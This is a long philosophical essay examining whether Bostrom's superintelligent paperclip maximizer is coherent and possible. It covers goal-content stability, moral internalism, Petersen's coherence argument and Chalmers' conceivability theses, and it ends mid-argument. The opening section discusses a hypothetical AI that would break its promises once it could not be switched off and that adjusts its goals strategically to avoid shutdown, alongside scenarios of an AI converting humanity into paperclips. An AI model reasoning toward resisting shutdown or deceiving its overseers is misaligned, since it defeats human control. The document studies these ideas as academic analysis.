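Miller and colleagues challenge the assumption that changing an agent's goal doesn't affect how others behave. In their story, a machine that cares only about paperclips reaches roughly human intelligence, and its programmers start to worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. It could promise not to, but they would probably realize that it would have every reason to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes, expecting to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it extends its concern to all of humanity. When it becomes superintelligent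 and could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

A simple game shows how such a change can benefit the agent. Suppose the agent can make 100 paperclips if Alice gives it steel and only 20 if she does not. It promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 10 paperclips. Once it has the steel, an agent that cares only about paperclips will keep the reward, since 100 is more than 90. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent makes 20. Now suppose the agent first changes its goal, where Alice can see it do so, and counts a broken promise as a loss of 50 paperclips. Breaking its promise would now be worth 50 to it and keeping it 90, so it will give her the reward. Alice supplies the steel, and the agent ends up with 90 paperclips. The change was right even by the agent's original goal. The game is theirs, though the numbers are only an illustration.

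Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best behaviour sometimes includes changing its goal, so the agent cannot always behave in the best way and keep its old goal, even if it knows which behaviour is best. In their example, a villain has a gun and a scanner that reads the agent's goal, and will shoot unless the agent adopts a different one. The argument requires that the agent care how others will treat it, and that they can observe its goal at least in part.

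A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies make them to hurt it and thereby serve its original goal. But changing its goals can also work against the original one. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new goal, peace with an enormous number of thumbtacks is worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer has consented to both changes and ends up wanting no paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule, when it made the first change, that any later change must also be an improvement by its original goal.

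Miller and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on the agent's surroundings. They do not discuss the single-agent statement, so the last column of this table applies their account to it.

| Surroundings | What they expect to happen to the original goal | Whether the single-agent statement could be true there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is by far the most powerful | It has no need to change it | Yes, and for as long as it has no rivals |
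| A few others are powerful enough to matter | It will probably modify it | Yes, until the first change |
| Many equal rivals, where falling slightly behind means death | Under certain plausible conditions, it gives up nearly all of it | Only briefly, if at all |

In the last case, every agent that gives slightly more weight to winning than its rivals do gains resources from them, and the losers die. The survivors may end up with almost the same goal. Even then, Miller and colleagues think the weight on paperclips would probably not fall to zero, because the original agent would have protected it with a rule of the kind just described.

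These cases count against the agent's persistence but not its existence. The single-agent statement does not specify how long the agent lasts, so it can be true even if the agent changes its goal the following week. Someone who wants to imagine a lasting agent can also leave out the rivals. Similarly, Miller and colleagues say that their examples refute "strong" orthogonality, on which almost any goal fits any level of intelligence in *every* environment, but not "weak" orthogonality, on which the two fit in *some* environment. (Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, about whether such an agent needs a peculiar design.) They described the machine as violating the orthogonality thesis in the title of their January 2020 draft, and added the word "strong" in the published title. They accept that a machine could have the goal of maximizing paperclips, but they say that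 this follows from the orthogonality thesis, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the thesis.

A more damaging possibility is that only certain goals can stay stable when a powerful, limited system reflects on itself. Yudkowsky reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives this some significant probability, though he warns that he may be misquoting him. One reason might be that a system can train its later versions reliably only on goals about its own sense data. If so, a machine that wanted paperclips in the world might drift towards wanting its cameras to register paperclips, even if it were alone in the universe. Christiano did not consider this the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky accepts that a difficulty like this, affecting only some goals, would count against his version of the thesis. Whether the drift would show that the agent is incoherent or only short-lived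 depends on whether it could do any serious thinking before the drift began.

### The objection that the ideal is useless

Decker (2006), in *Modality, Rationalism, and Conditionals*, discusses the complaint that ideal conceivability is no use to us because none of us is an ideal reasoner. We can never be sure that better reasoning would not defeat our justification. So even if ideal conceivability guaranteed possibility, we could never tell whether something was ideally conceivable.

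Decker divides the claim that a statement is ideally conceivable into two parts. The first is that somebody could conceive of it, which a person can establish by doing so. The second is that no better reasoning could undermine this conception, which no single act of conceiving can establish because it is a claim about what cannot happen. Decker compares the second part to an optician's claim that a pair of flexible titanium frames is unbreakable. We cannot prove this by looking at the frames, but if we try hard to break them, ask stronger friends to try, and always fail, the best explanation may be that nobody can. Similarly, if we and our colleagues have made an honest effort to defeat a conception and failed, the best explanation may be that nothing would defeat it. Secunda facie conceivability is thus evidence of ideal conceivability.

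Decker accepts that this evidence is not conclusive, and that it is not a priori because it rests on our knowledge that we made the attempts and that they failed. He would therefore rather argue directly from secunda facie conceivability to the conclusion that something is probably possible than claim an ideal status that nobody can confirm. He still finds a use for ideal conceivability. If it does guarantee possibility, critics who grant that a conception has survived every test cannot just say that it might be mistaken, but have to produce the better reasoning that would defeat it.

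Failing to find a contradiction in Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is stronger evidence that the agent is coherent if the search was likely to find any contradiction that existed. Suppose, only for illustration, that coherence and a hidden contradiction start out equally likely. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a contradiction that existed, finding none raises the probability of coherence from 50% to about 91%. If it had a 10% chance, the probability rises to only about 53%. People looking for a contradiction have mostly examined short descriptions of the agent, which leave out the four details where a contradiction would be most likely to appear, so the search so far seems closer to the second case.

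### Judging a better reasoner

A further difficulty is peculiar to this subject. Asking whether a flying pig is ideally conceivable means asking what a better reasoner would conclude about a pig, but Bostrom's agent is itself a better reasoner than we are. A better reasoner judging the agent would know things about superior reasoning that we don't, and those are the things missing from our conception of the agent.

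We can know some things about a mind that outclasses ours without being able to follow its thoughts. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) repeats Yudkowsky's argument that a beginner cannot predict a chess grandmaster's moves, because a beginner who could do so could play just as well by making those moves. But the beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win, and will build up an advantage in pieces and position along the way.

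Even a chess beginner who knows no good moves can see that a grandmaster could conceivably try to lose as quickly as possible, because knowing where moves lead is as useful for losing as for winning. A defender of the paperclip maximizer could say that we can likewise see that foresight is useful for any goal, even though we have little foresight ourselves.

The comparison is helpful, but a beginner at chess knows the rules, including what counts as a move and what counts as losing, and so can be confident that the grandmaster's aim does not interfere with the skill. Nobody has a list of the rules for reasoning well about everything. Such reasoning includes forming new concepts, deciding what to investigate and rebuilding the reasoner itself, and we wanted a better reasoner to tell us whether an agent's goal can stay the same through all of that. Some philosophers would say that reasoning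 well also includes grasping moral truth.

A human could show that the agent is not ideally conceivable by finding a real contradiction in it, because proofs of impossibility hold for better reasoners too. Turing's theorem, for example, limits programs far more intelligent than Turing. There is no comparably short way to show that the agent is coherent. That would take a complete design, like the one geometers have for the seventeen-sided polygon, or a general proof that no contradiction could arise. Without either, anyone who calls the agent ideally conceivable is predicting the result of an investigation they cannot carry out. The beginner's prediction about the chess game is also of this kind, but it is much safer because grandmasters have played beginners many times.

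## Possible a priori links between intelligence and goals

A critic could show that Bostrom's agent is incoherent without being as intelligent as the agent. It would be enough to show by reasoning alone that great intelligence requires goals incompatible with caring only about paperclips. The single-agent statement would then contain a contradiction, so it would not be ideally conceivable, however carefully anyone imagined it.

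Not every proposed link would do this much damage. Some would contradict the single-agent statement as Bostrom means it, with "intelligence" standing for instrumental skill. Others contradict it only if words such as "intelligence" or "knowledge" mean something richer than he intended. And some make the agent improbable without making it contradictory, just as fifty heads in a row are improbable. (A link that held in every possible world, but that nobody could discover by reasoning, would not count against ideal conceivability at all.)

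Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, an essay on machines that design ever more intelligent machines, asks whether intelligence constrains values. On Hume's view, as Chalmers describes it, a system with any degree of intelligence and rationality could have any values. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". But Chalmers notes that intelligence and rationality might not correlate, that Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and that intelligence could constrain values without favouring moral ones. He leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

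In a note he adds that goals are certainly independent of reasoning about facts and means in some possible designs, "at least in limited systems". He finds it less obvious that all AIs would have such a design, or that it would be an effective route to AI. He does not bring his kinds of conceivability into this discussion, but if Kant's thesis is true, we could presumably establish it by reasoning alone. Anyone who is unsure whether Hume or Kant is right should therefore also be unsure whether Bostrom's agent is ideally conceivable.

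Dung argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Such a link would limit what a paperclip maximizer could do, not just how we should describe it.

### Moral truths that move whoever knows them

Many people object that anything so clever would see that paperclips don't matter. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, develops this thought from Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. In the same way, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals accordingly. Spelled out, the argument runs:

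1. There are objective moral truths, and devoting everything to paperclips goes against them.
2. A superintelligent agent would know these truths.
3. Knowing a moral truth necessarily moves an agent to act on it.
4. So a superintelligent agent would want to act morally, and paperclips would not be its only final goal.

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, and internalism is the claim that moral judgement necessarily motivates. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of assumptions that would force a superintelligent AI to act on objective morality. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about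 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

The post compares moral truths with mathematical ones to support the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truths. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and if it could work out mathematical facts, which nobody can see or touch, it could work out moral facts too. One commenter replied that Euclid's parallel postulate seemed self-evident until mathematicians discovered consistent geometries without it, and that a mind that didn't share our moral starting points might likewise develop a consistent morality of its own. A realist can answer that only one of these moralities is true, but then has to explain how reasoning alone would identify the true one.

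Even if it would, the first two premises give us only an agent that knows right from wrong, so the argument depends on premise 3, that such knowledge motivates whoever has it. Dung tests this claim with the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but feels no pull to act on it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes good papers on our duties to others and gives sound advice but never helps anyone. Strict internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. They usually accept that someone like the professor could exist but deny that she makes genuine moral judgements, because she uses "ought" only in inverted commas, for example, or lacks a concept she appears to have.

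Dung takes internalism to be a claim about when we may credit someone with a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict what a clever machine will do after studying ethics. He imagines a superintelligence that condemns killing and then kills everyone. A strict internalist would conclude only that its condemnation was not a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

The numbered argument therefore uses "know" in two senses. If a person must be moved by a moral truth to know it, premise 3 is true by definition, but then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that the agent knows any moral truths. If knowing a moral truth only means being able to state it, defend it and apply it correctly to new cases, a superintelligence would presumably know it, but the professor also knows it and does nothing. The argument needs one sense of the word that makes both premises true.

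Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates a person who is psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that other motives can defeat this motivation. A paperclip maximizer is not psychologically normal, and whether it is practically rational is part of the dispute.

Yudkowsky identifies the stronger doctrine that the argument depends on. On his reading, most modern internalists hold that a person who calls something right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates *her*. The orthogonality thesis conflicts only with what he calls "universalist moral internalism", the doctrine that what is right must, by definition, motivate every being that understands it. He lists several responses that someone who believes this could give when faced with a paperclip maximizer. They could say that it isn't really intelligent, even though it is building structures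 around stars to capture their energy, or that it doesn't truly understand rightness, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about rightness. Neither response gives us any reason to expect the machine to fail at anything.

A third response is that a paperclip maximizer must have some defect that makes it less capable. This would pass Dung's test, and if reasoning alone could establish it, Bostrom's agent would be incoherent a priori. But universalist internalism gives no argument for such a defect, because we can't learn from a definition of "right" what a machine needs to predict and plan. Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody who has seriously studied these questions and still defends the doctrine. Since he is the best-known advocate of the orthogonality thesis, that may reflect whom he talks to.

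Bostrom does not need to win the argument about internalism. Hume thought that a belief, even a belief about what is good, cannot motivate anyone without a desire, and this would block the argument at once. Bostrom gives three ways in which his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- Great intelligence might not require the agent to acquire any beliefs that motivate by themselves.
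- Someone might build a system that reasons superbly but is so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

These replies work better as defenses of the thesis than of the single-agent statement. An agent whose desire for paperclips overrides its moral beliefs is still moved a little by those beliefs. If two plans promised the same number of paperclips, it might choose the kinder one, so paperclips would not strictly be its *only* final goal. This would reassure hardly anyone who fears the agent. The system without beliefs or desires avoids the problem only if we use "final goal" in a thin sense that doesn't require desires. The remaining reply, that the agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, fully defends the single-agent statement, but a defender has to explain how a mind could surpass us at reasoning in general and never acquire such beliefs. Bostrom suggests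 that fully grasping moral facts may take a separate faculty, which would explain it.

Critics on the forums find these replies too quick. *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals. That seems right if every sufficiently intelligent agent must grasp these truths and they override other motives, but Bostrom's first two replies deny those two points. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* answers the point about standing desires by claiming that an agent obsessed with paperclips would recognize, once it experienced pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about. People do overcome instinctive disgust by reflection, but usually because they also care about something else, such as fairness.

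The post also argues that imagining a smart paperclip maximizer tells us little about what an AI would be like. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except that it denies evolution, yet we should still expect a superintelligent AI to accept evolution. This is a fair point about what to expect, but it concedes that the maximizer is conceivable. A brilliant creationist with one fixed error would be very odd, but nobody thinks the description contradicts itself. The post accepts that a superintelligence might gain only instrumental rationality, which it calls possible but not the most likely scenario, and puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50%. *Against Coercion* (2026) is similarly cautious, giving humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, while noting that agents can break moral laws,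 though not physical ones. In these versions, moral realism makes the paperclip maximizer less likely, and the agent is incoherent only if we define moral knowledge as requiring motivation.

### Intelligence that can question its own goals

Even someone who doesn't believe in moral truths that motivate by themselves can doubt that a brilliant mind would keep a pointless goal. It may be enough that the mind can ask whether its goal is a good one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this ability to criticize the usual argument that AI might destroy humanity. On their account, the argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises on suitable readings, but argue that the first concerns *general* intelligence, which is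 human intelligence and more of it, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that threatened humanity would need the general's kind of flexibility. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Yet they also suppose that it would never think that some things matter more than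 winning at Go, a limit that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

They do not claim that a paperclip maximizer is inconceivable, and they grant that the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence. But a critic could use their reasoning against Bostrom's agent as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent greatly exceeds humans in virtually every cognitive domain.
2. Humans can reflect on their final goals and revise them.
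3. So a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals at least as well.
4. Any agent that reflected well on an exclusive devotion to paperclips would abandon it.
5. So no superintelligent agent that reflects on its goals keeps this one.

The definition in premise 1 comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Häggström accepts that it covers ethical reasoning. The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which says that good reflection would lead a paperclip maximizer to give up paperclips. Häggström and Dung both reject this premise, using the same reasoning that leads Gandhi to refuse the pill. If the maximizer wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

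Häggström points out that "could have" is ambiguous when we distinguish thoughts the Go machine could have from those it could not. The machine can certainly *consider* whether killing all humans has negative utility, but whether it can *conclude* this depends partly on whether it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes people less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, provided that killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means more suffering, or more breaches of the Ten Commandments, the machine may well accept the claim and still not care.

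Müller and Cannon can point out that people reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible partly because they don't know clearly what they want, so changing their goals need not be a sign of greater intelligence. Dung adds that we might compare an AI's final goal to basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by reflection. He also thinks that in many current AI systems a process separate from the system's reasoning fixes the final goals, which may not be true of humans.

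The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems was simply better. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable goal of making paperclips, and the Moral Realism Tall Order would rule that out.

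The circularity matters less for conceivability than for prediction. Someone who imagines the agent may specify that it judges everything, including its goals, by the expected number of paperclips. The critic then has to find a contradiction in that description. Müller and Cannon call it an "empirical fact" that humans revise their goals, and facts about one species don't show what is true of all minds. Greater intelligence may make goal revision more likely. But if "general intelligence" means only the *ability* to question one's goals, a paperclip maximizer can have it and still keep its goal. The agent becomes incoherent if we count a mind as generally intelligent only when it also reaches the right goals, but that changes the definition.

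### Definitions that include reasonable ends

Some philosophers make this change openly, and count an agent as rational or intelligent only if its ends are reasonable. They can then argue:

1. An agent is intelligent only if its final goals are reasonable.
2. Maximizing paperclips for their own sake is not a reasonable goal.
3. So no intelligent agent, and hence no superintelligent one, has this as its only final goal.

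The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on how premise 1 uses the word "intelligent". Anyone may use the word that way, but doing so doesn't change what agents can do. If a chess federation ruled that nobody who cheats at cards can be a grandmaster, the sentence "Some grandmaster cheats at cards" would become contradictory. A card cheat who could beat everyone else at chess could still do so, and we would need only a new word for people who play that well.

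We can likewise call an agent *capable* if it predicts, plans and finds means far better than any human. Bostrom's version of the single-agent statement then becomes "There is a capable agent whose only final goal is to maximize paperclips." Premise 1 has no bearing on this sentence. The imagined factory also stays the same, and only the set of sentences it verifies has changed. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent is powerful enough to enclose stars, it makes no practical difference whether a definition counts it as intelligent.

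*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids this dispute by distinguishing intelligence from wisdom. Intelligence is optimizing for a given goal, while wisdom includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. On this usage, a paperclip maximizer can be superintelligent but entirely unwise. Bostrom had roughly this in mind when he refused to take sides on Parfit's hedonist.

Yudkowsky also doesn't want orthogonality to be true merely because of how he defined the problem. If certain goals were especially hard to keep stable, he would count that against the thesis. So under the thin definition, a critic has to show that the agent would be bad at something, but the definition doesn't make the single-agent statement true.

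Parfit's hedonist seems to be a case in which an unreasonable goal makes someone worse at instrumental reasoning. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of him. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan she must therefore plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, even though her Tuesday self will remember the whole plot. Petersen takes this to show that Hortense's practical reasoning is incoherent and that she lacks the instrumental skill that Bostrom grants to Parfit's hedonist.

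Hortense wastes effort because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she wants on Tuesday. The strangeness of her preference is not enough to cause the waste. Street wanted to defend the rationality of indifference to future Tuesdays, and she described a creature for whom it would be coherent. Every Tuesday this creature changes so that it still feels pain but doesn't mind it, so it has no reason to cancel and nobody to plot against.

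Like Hortense, a paperclip maximizer has strange preferences, but they don't conflict over time. It prefers the outcome with more paperclips on every day of the week, so it never has to outwit its later self. If Hortense is irrational in a way that even Bostrom should recognize, that gives us no reason to think a paperclip maximizer is irrational too. A critic may still call the machine unreasonable, as Parfit would call his hedonist, but that makes it incoherent only under the richer definition.

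### Working out what the goal is

Petersen nevertheless thinks that coherence could lead a paperclip maximizer to ethics, by a longer route. He begins by noting that its goal is unclear, and not only about staples. The goal leaves open whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long, if they are so flimsy that they would snap in use, or if they could never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out the answers itself.

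But it is hard to see how anything could *learn* a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and answers that coherence can serve as the standard. An agent can make a vague goal precise by looking for the version that best fits its beliefs and everything else it wants, as people do when they work out what they really want from life. Coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but, he argues, too formal to count as a goal. If he is right, Häggström was wrong to assume that a machine could judge its goal only by the goal it already has.

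From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence with a complex final goal must work out the details of that goal by seeking coherence.
2. Coherence requires it to treat the goals of its later selves as continuous with its own.
3. Since programs can split, merge and copy themselves, there is no sharp line between its later selves and its other successors, nor between its earlier selves and the people who designed it.
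4. So it must also seek coherence with its designers' goals, and with the goals of the people who influenced them, until it takes account of everyone's.
5. To form one's own goals by seeking coherence among everyone's goals is, more or less, to reason ethically.
6. So a superintelligence with a complex final goal would be ethical.

The argument depends most on the step in premise 4 from successors back to designers, which Petersen acknowledges adding to ideas he finds in Bostrom. A paperclip maximizer has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, since they will affect how many paperclips there are, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' purposes. Those purposes are evidence about what the designers meant by "paperclip", but only a machine that already wants to do what they meant would treat them as authoritative. Similarly, a woman whose parents raised her to run the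 family shop can understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a dentist without any incoherence in her plans.

Petersen also considers the objection that coherence is too weak to produce ethics. The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. Petersen answers that a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs, above all that there are no sharp boundaries between persons, and that coherence with these beliefs would be enough to produce ethics. But a machine can believe that there is no deep difference between its later self and a stranger and conclude only that neither matters except as a means to paperclips. The belief makes it irrational in some cases to favour oneself over others, but this agent never favoured itself for its own sake, so the belief need not change its goal.

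Premise 1 also limits what the argument could show about Bostrom's agent, because it rests on the difficulty engineers face in writing a complex goal into a program ahead of time. Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly. Someone might define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each to a stated tolerance, and build a machine to make as many as possible. If such a goal were enough to get a superintelligence going, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". The single-agent statement needs only one coherent case, so Bostrom's readers can imagine this machine.

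Petersen is "at least a bit inclined" to think that a superintelligence with a simple goal is impossible. He suggests that a goal may get part of its content from the means available for reaching it, so a mind with an enormous range of means could not have a simple goal. If reasoning alone could establish this, it would be an a priori link between intelligence and goals. A superintelligence could still have a goal about paperclips, since such a goal can be complicated. Petersen offers the idea as a "maybe", and without it his argument shows at most that the imagined agent is unlikely. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be what he calls superethical at about 30%.

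*value convergence through rational inquiry*, a more recent forum post, offers the related hypothesis that an AI's values may converge on better ones if it investigates what the words in its goals refer to. The writer asks whether we would call an imagined superintelligence of the 1800s a success if it permitted slavery without question. The hypothesis is exploratory and the writer wants researchers to test it by experiment, so it does not bear on whether a machine with some other pattern of values is coherent.

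### Evolution and selection

Recent critics have mostly stopped looking for a contradiction and now argue from how intelligence arises. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they served organisms' needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Evolved intelligence is therefore "inherently value-laden".

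This shows at most that a mind needs *some* values to decide what is worth learning. A paperclip maximizer has some, and its interest in paperclips gives it reasons to study metals, electricity and people. Dung's test requires more, namely a reason why the abilities require one set of goals rather than another. The evidence is also empirical rather than a priori, and because it comes from organisms shaped by natural selection, it does not settle what a mind with a different history could want.

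*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* comes closer to a claim about all agents. It argues that anything that pursues a goal has to rank its options as better and worse, and so develops a kind of value system. But this reasoning applies only to the steps towards the final goal, and the agent can still take that goal for granted. The post concludes that this weakens the orthogonality thesis only if such value reasoning interferes with pursuing the goal, and concedes that it may not. If Yudkowsky is right that a paperclip maximizer needs to answer only factual questions, its ranking of plans is not a moral opinion in any case.

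A forum post from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, separates the logical claim that arbitrarily strange goals are possible from a claim about which goals we should expect to find. Agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open have an advantage over other agents. If goals do tend in one direction, the post predicts that they tend toward improving intelligence itself, rather than toward human morality or paperclips. This is a claim about which minds win a competition, so it doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer that exists until it loses to a rival.

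There are many possibilities between a world in which any goal can accompany great intelligence and one in which only morality can. Häggström describes them with a picture he takes from Armstrong, in which an AI's final goal is a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the AI revises it. According to the orthogonality thesis, the point could settle almost anywhere, and according to the Moral Realism Tall Order, it could settle in just one place. But perhaps there are a few hundred places where it could settle, or a few million. A link of that kind could refute the general statement without refuting the single-agent statement, provided that one of those places was a devotion to paperclips.

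## From conceivability to possibility outside the consciousness debate

Even if a complete investigation showed that the single-agent statement is ideally conceivable, both positively and negatively, it would not immediately follow that Bostrom's agent is possible, because conceivability concerns what thinkers can coherently suppose and possibility concerns what could exist, whether or not anyone thinks about it.

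The relevant kind of possibility is metaphysical possibility, the broadest objective kind, which may include worlds with other laws of nature. Chalmers suggests thinking of a metaphysically possible world as one that God might have created. Nothing in our universe can travel at a billion metres per second, but God could presumably have created a world with a higher speed limit. Chalmers defends the step from conceivability to metaphysical possibility mainly to attack materialism about consciousness, and he does not himself extend it to the goals of artificial agents.

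### Water and XYZ

Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and nobody could have worked this out by reasoning alone. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that it is nevertheless a necessary truth. If the lakes on another planet held a different compound that looked and tasted like water and quenched thirst, on Kripke's view it would not be water, because "water" refers to the stuff in our own lakes, and that stuff is H2O. So "Water is not H2O" seems conceivable but is impossible, and many philosophers concluded that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility.

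Chalmers replies that we can consider the XYZ planet in two ways. We can treat it as a hypothesis about our own surroundings. If chemists discovered that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we should conclude that water is not H2O. Or we can take for granted that our lakes contain H2O and suppose that they had contained XYZ instead. If Kripke is right, they would then have contained no water, only something like it.

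"Water is not H2O" is therefore primarily conceivable, because reasoning alone cannot rule out that it is actually true. It is not secondarily conceivable, at least for someone who knows the chemistry, because it could not have been true given what water actually is. Possibility divides in the same way. A statement is primarily possible if it is true in some possible world when we suppose that world to be our own, and secondarily possible if it is true in some possible world considered as an alternative to our own. Philosophers usually mean secondary possibility when they call a statement metaphysically possible.

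Nothing in Kripke's argument suggests that the XYZ planet is impossible. The person who imagined it was wrong only to describe it as a place where water is not H2O. Chalmers finds the same pattern in Kripke's other examples. Hesperus and Phosphorus are ancient names for Venus, as seen in the evening and in the morning, so Hesperus could not have been a different thing from Phosphorus. But there could have been one bright body in the evening sky and another in the morning sky.

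### Chalmers' two theses

Goldbach's conjecture shows that prima facie conceivability is fallible, and water shows that primary conceivability does not guarantee secondary possibility. Chalmers formulates two theses that neither example refutes:

- *The positive thesis.* If a statement is ideally, primarily and positively conceivable, then it is primarily possible.
- *The negative thesis.* If a statement is ideally, primarily and negatively conceivable, then it is primarily possible.

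He considers the positive thesis "almost certainly true" and the negative thesis "very likely true". The negative thesis is at least as strong, since whatever is positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable. It may be stronger, since there may be statements that nobody could either rule out or coherently imagine to be true. He says only that secunda facie positive conceivability, the most anyone can now claim for Bostrom's agent, is an extremely good guide to primary possibility.

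### Zombies and strong necessities

Chalmers' main use for these theses is the zombie argument. Let P be a complete description of the world in the language of microphysics, and let Q be the statement that someone is conscious. In outline, the argument goes:

1. "P is true and Q is false" is ideally conceivable.
2. If it is ideally conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then it is also secondarily possible, or Russellian monism is true.
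4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.
5. So materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Premise 4 rests on an image of Kripke's. If a world physically identical to ours could lack consciousness, then God still had more to do after fixing all the physical facts. Premise 3 allows for an exception because "mass" may behave like "water". Physics describes what mass does, such as resisting acceleration, and perhaps a different property does the same things in another world. According to Russellian monism, consciousness depends on the underlying nature of the properties that play these roles in our world. If so, we might be leaving out that nature when we imagine zombies.

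Many materialists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Chalmers argues that they cannot use water as a precedent, because in that case the thinker has only misdescribed a world that is possible. These materialists have to say that no possible world fits the zombie description at all. "If P, then Q" would then be a strong necessity, a statement true in every possible world although its falsehood is ideally and positively conceivable. God's existence would be another example if God existed in every possible world but no reasoning could show it, since an atheist could then coherently imagine a godless world even though no such world was possible.

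Some materialists believe that strong necessities arise only for consciousness, and they try to explain why. The philosopher Christopher Hill, partly in work with Brian McLaughlin, argues that we think about brain states and experiences with separate mental faculties, so the two would seem only contingently connected even if they were the same thing. Chalmers answers that we presumably also think about colour and shape in different ways, which helps explain why we can conceive of a red square, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Hill has explained why zombies are conceivable, but he also needs to explain how they could still be impossible.

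In Brian Loar's explanation, as Chalmers presents it, our concepts of experience are like the concept a hiker has when she can recognize "that sort of cactus" on sight. A botanist may have a scientific name for the same species, and the hiker could not learn by reasoning alone that the two concepts refer to one kind of plant. But the hiker recognizes the cactus by how it looks, and another species might have looked the same, so this is only another case like water. Loar adds that our concepts of experience don't depend on any such contingent appearance. Chalmers objects that the contingent appearance is what explained how two such different concepts could refer to the same thing, so Loar has given up his explanation.

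These explanations are controversial, and even if one of them succeeds, it concerns consciousness. Someone who rejects the zombie inference for Hill's or Loar's reasons does not yet have a reason to reject the same inference about artificial agents. We don't recognize planning ability or goals from the inside the way we recognize pain. We attribute them to other people, animals and chess programs by considering what those systems do or would do.

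The materialist's claim about zombies also differs greatly from the claim that Bostrom's agent is impossible. Materialists say that the arrangement of particles we have could not exist without consciousness, but they do not rule out any arrangement. The single-agent statement requires only that some arrangement of some kind of matter amounts to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

### The inference for the paperclip maximizer

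The corresponding argument for Bostrom's agent is shorter than the argument about zombies:

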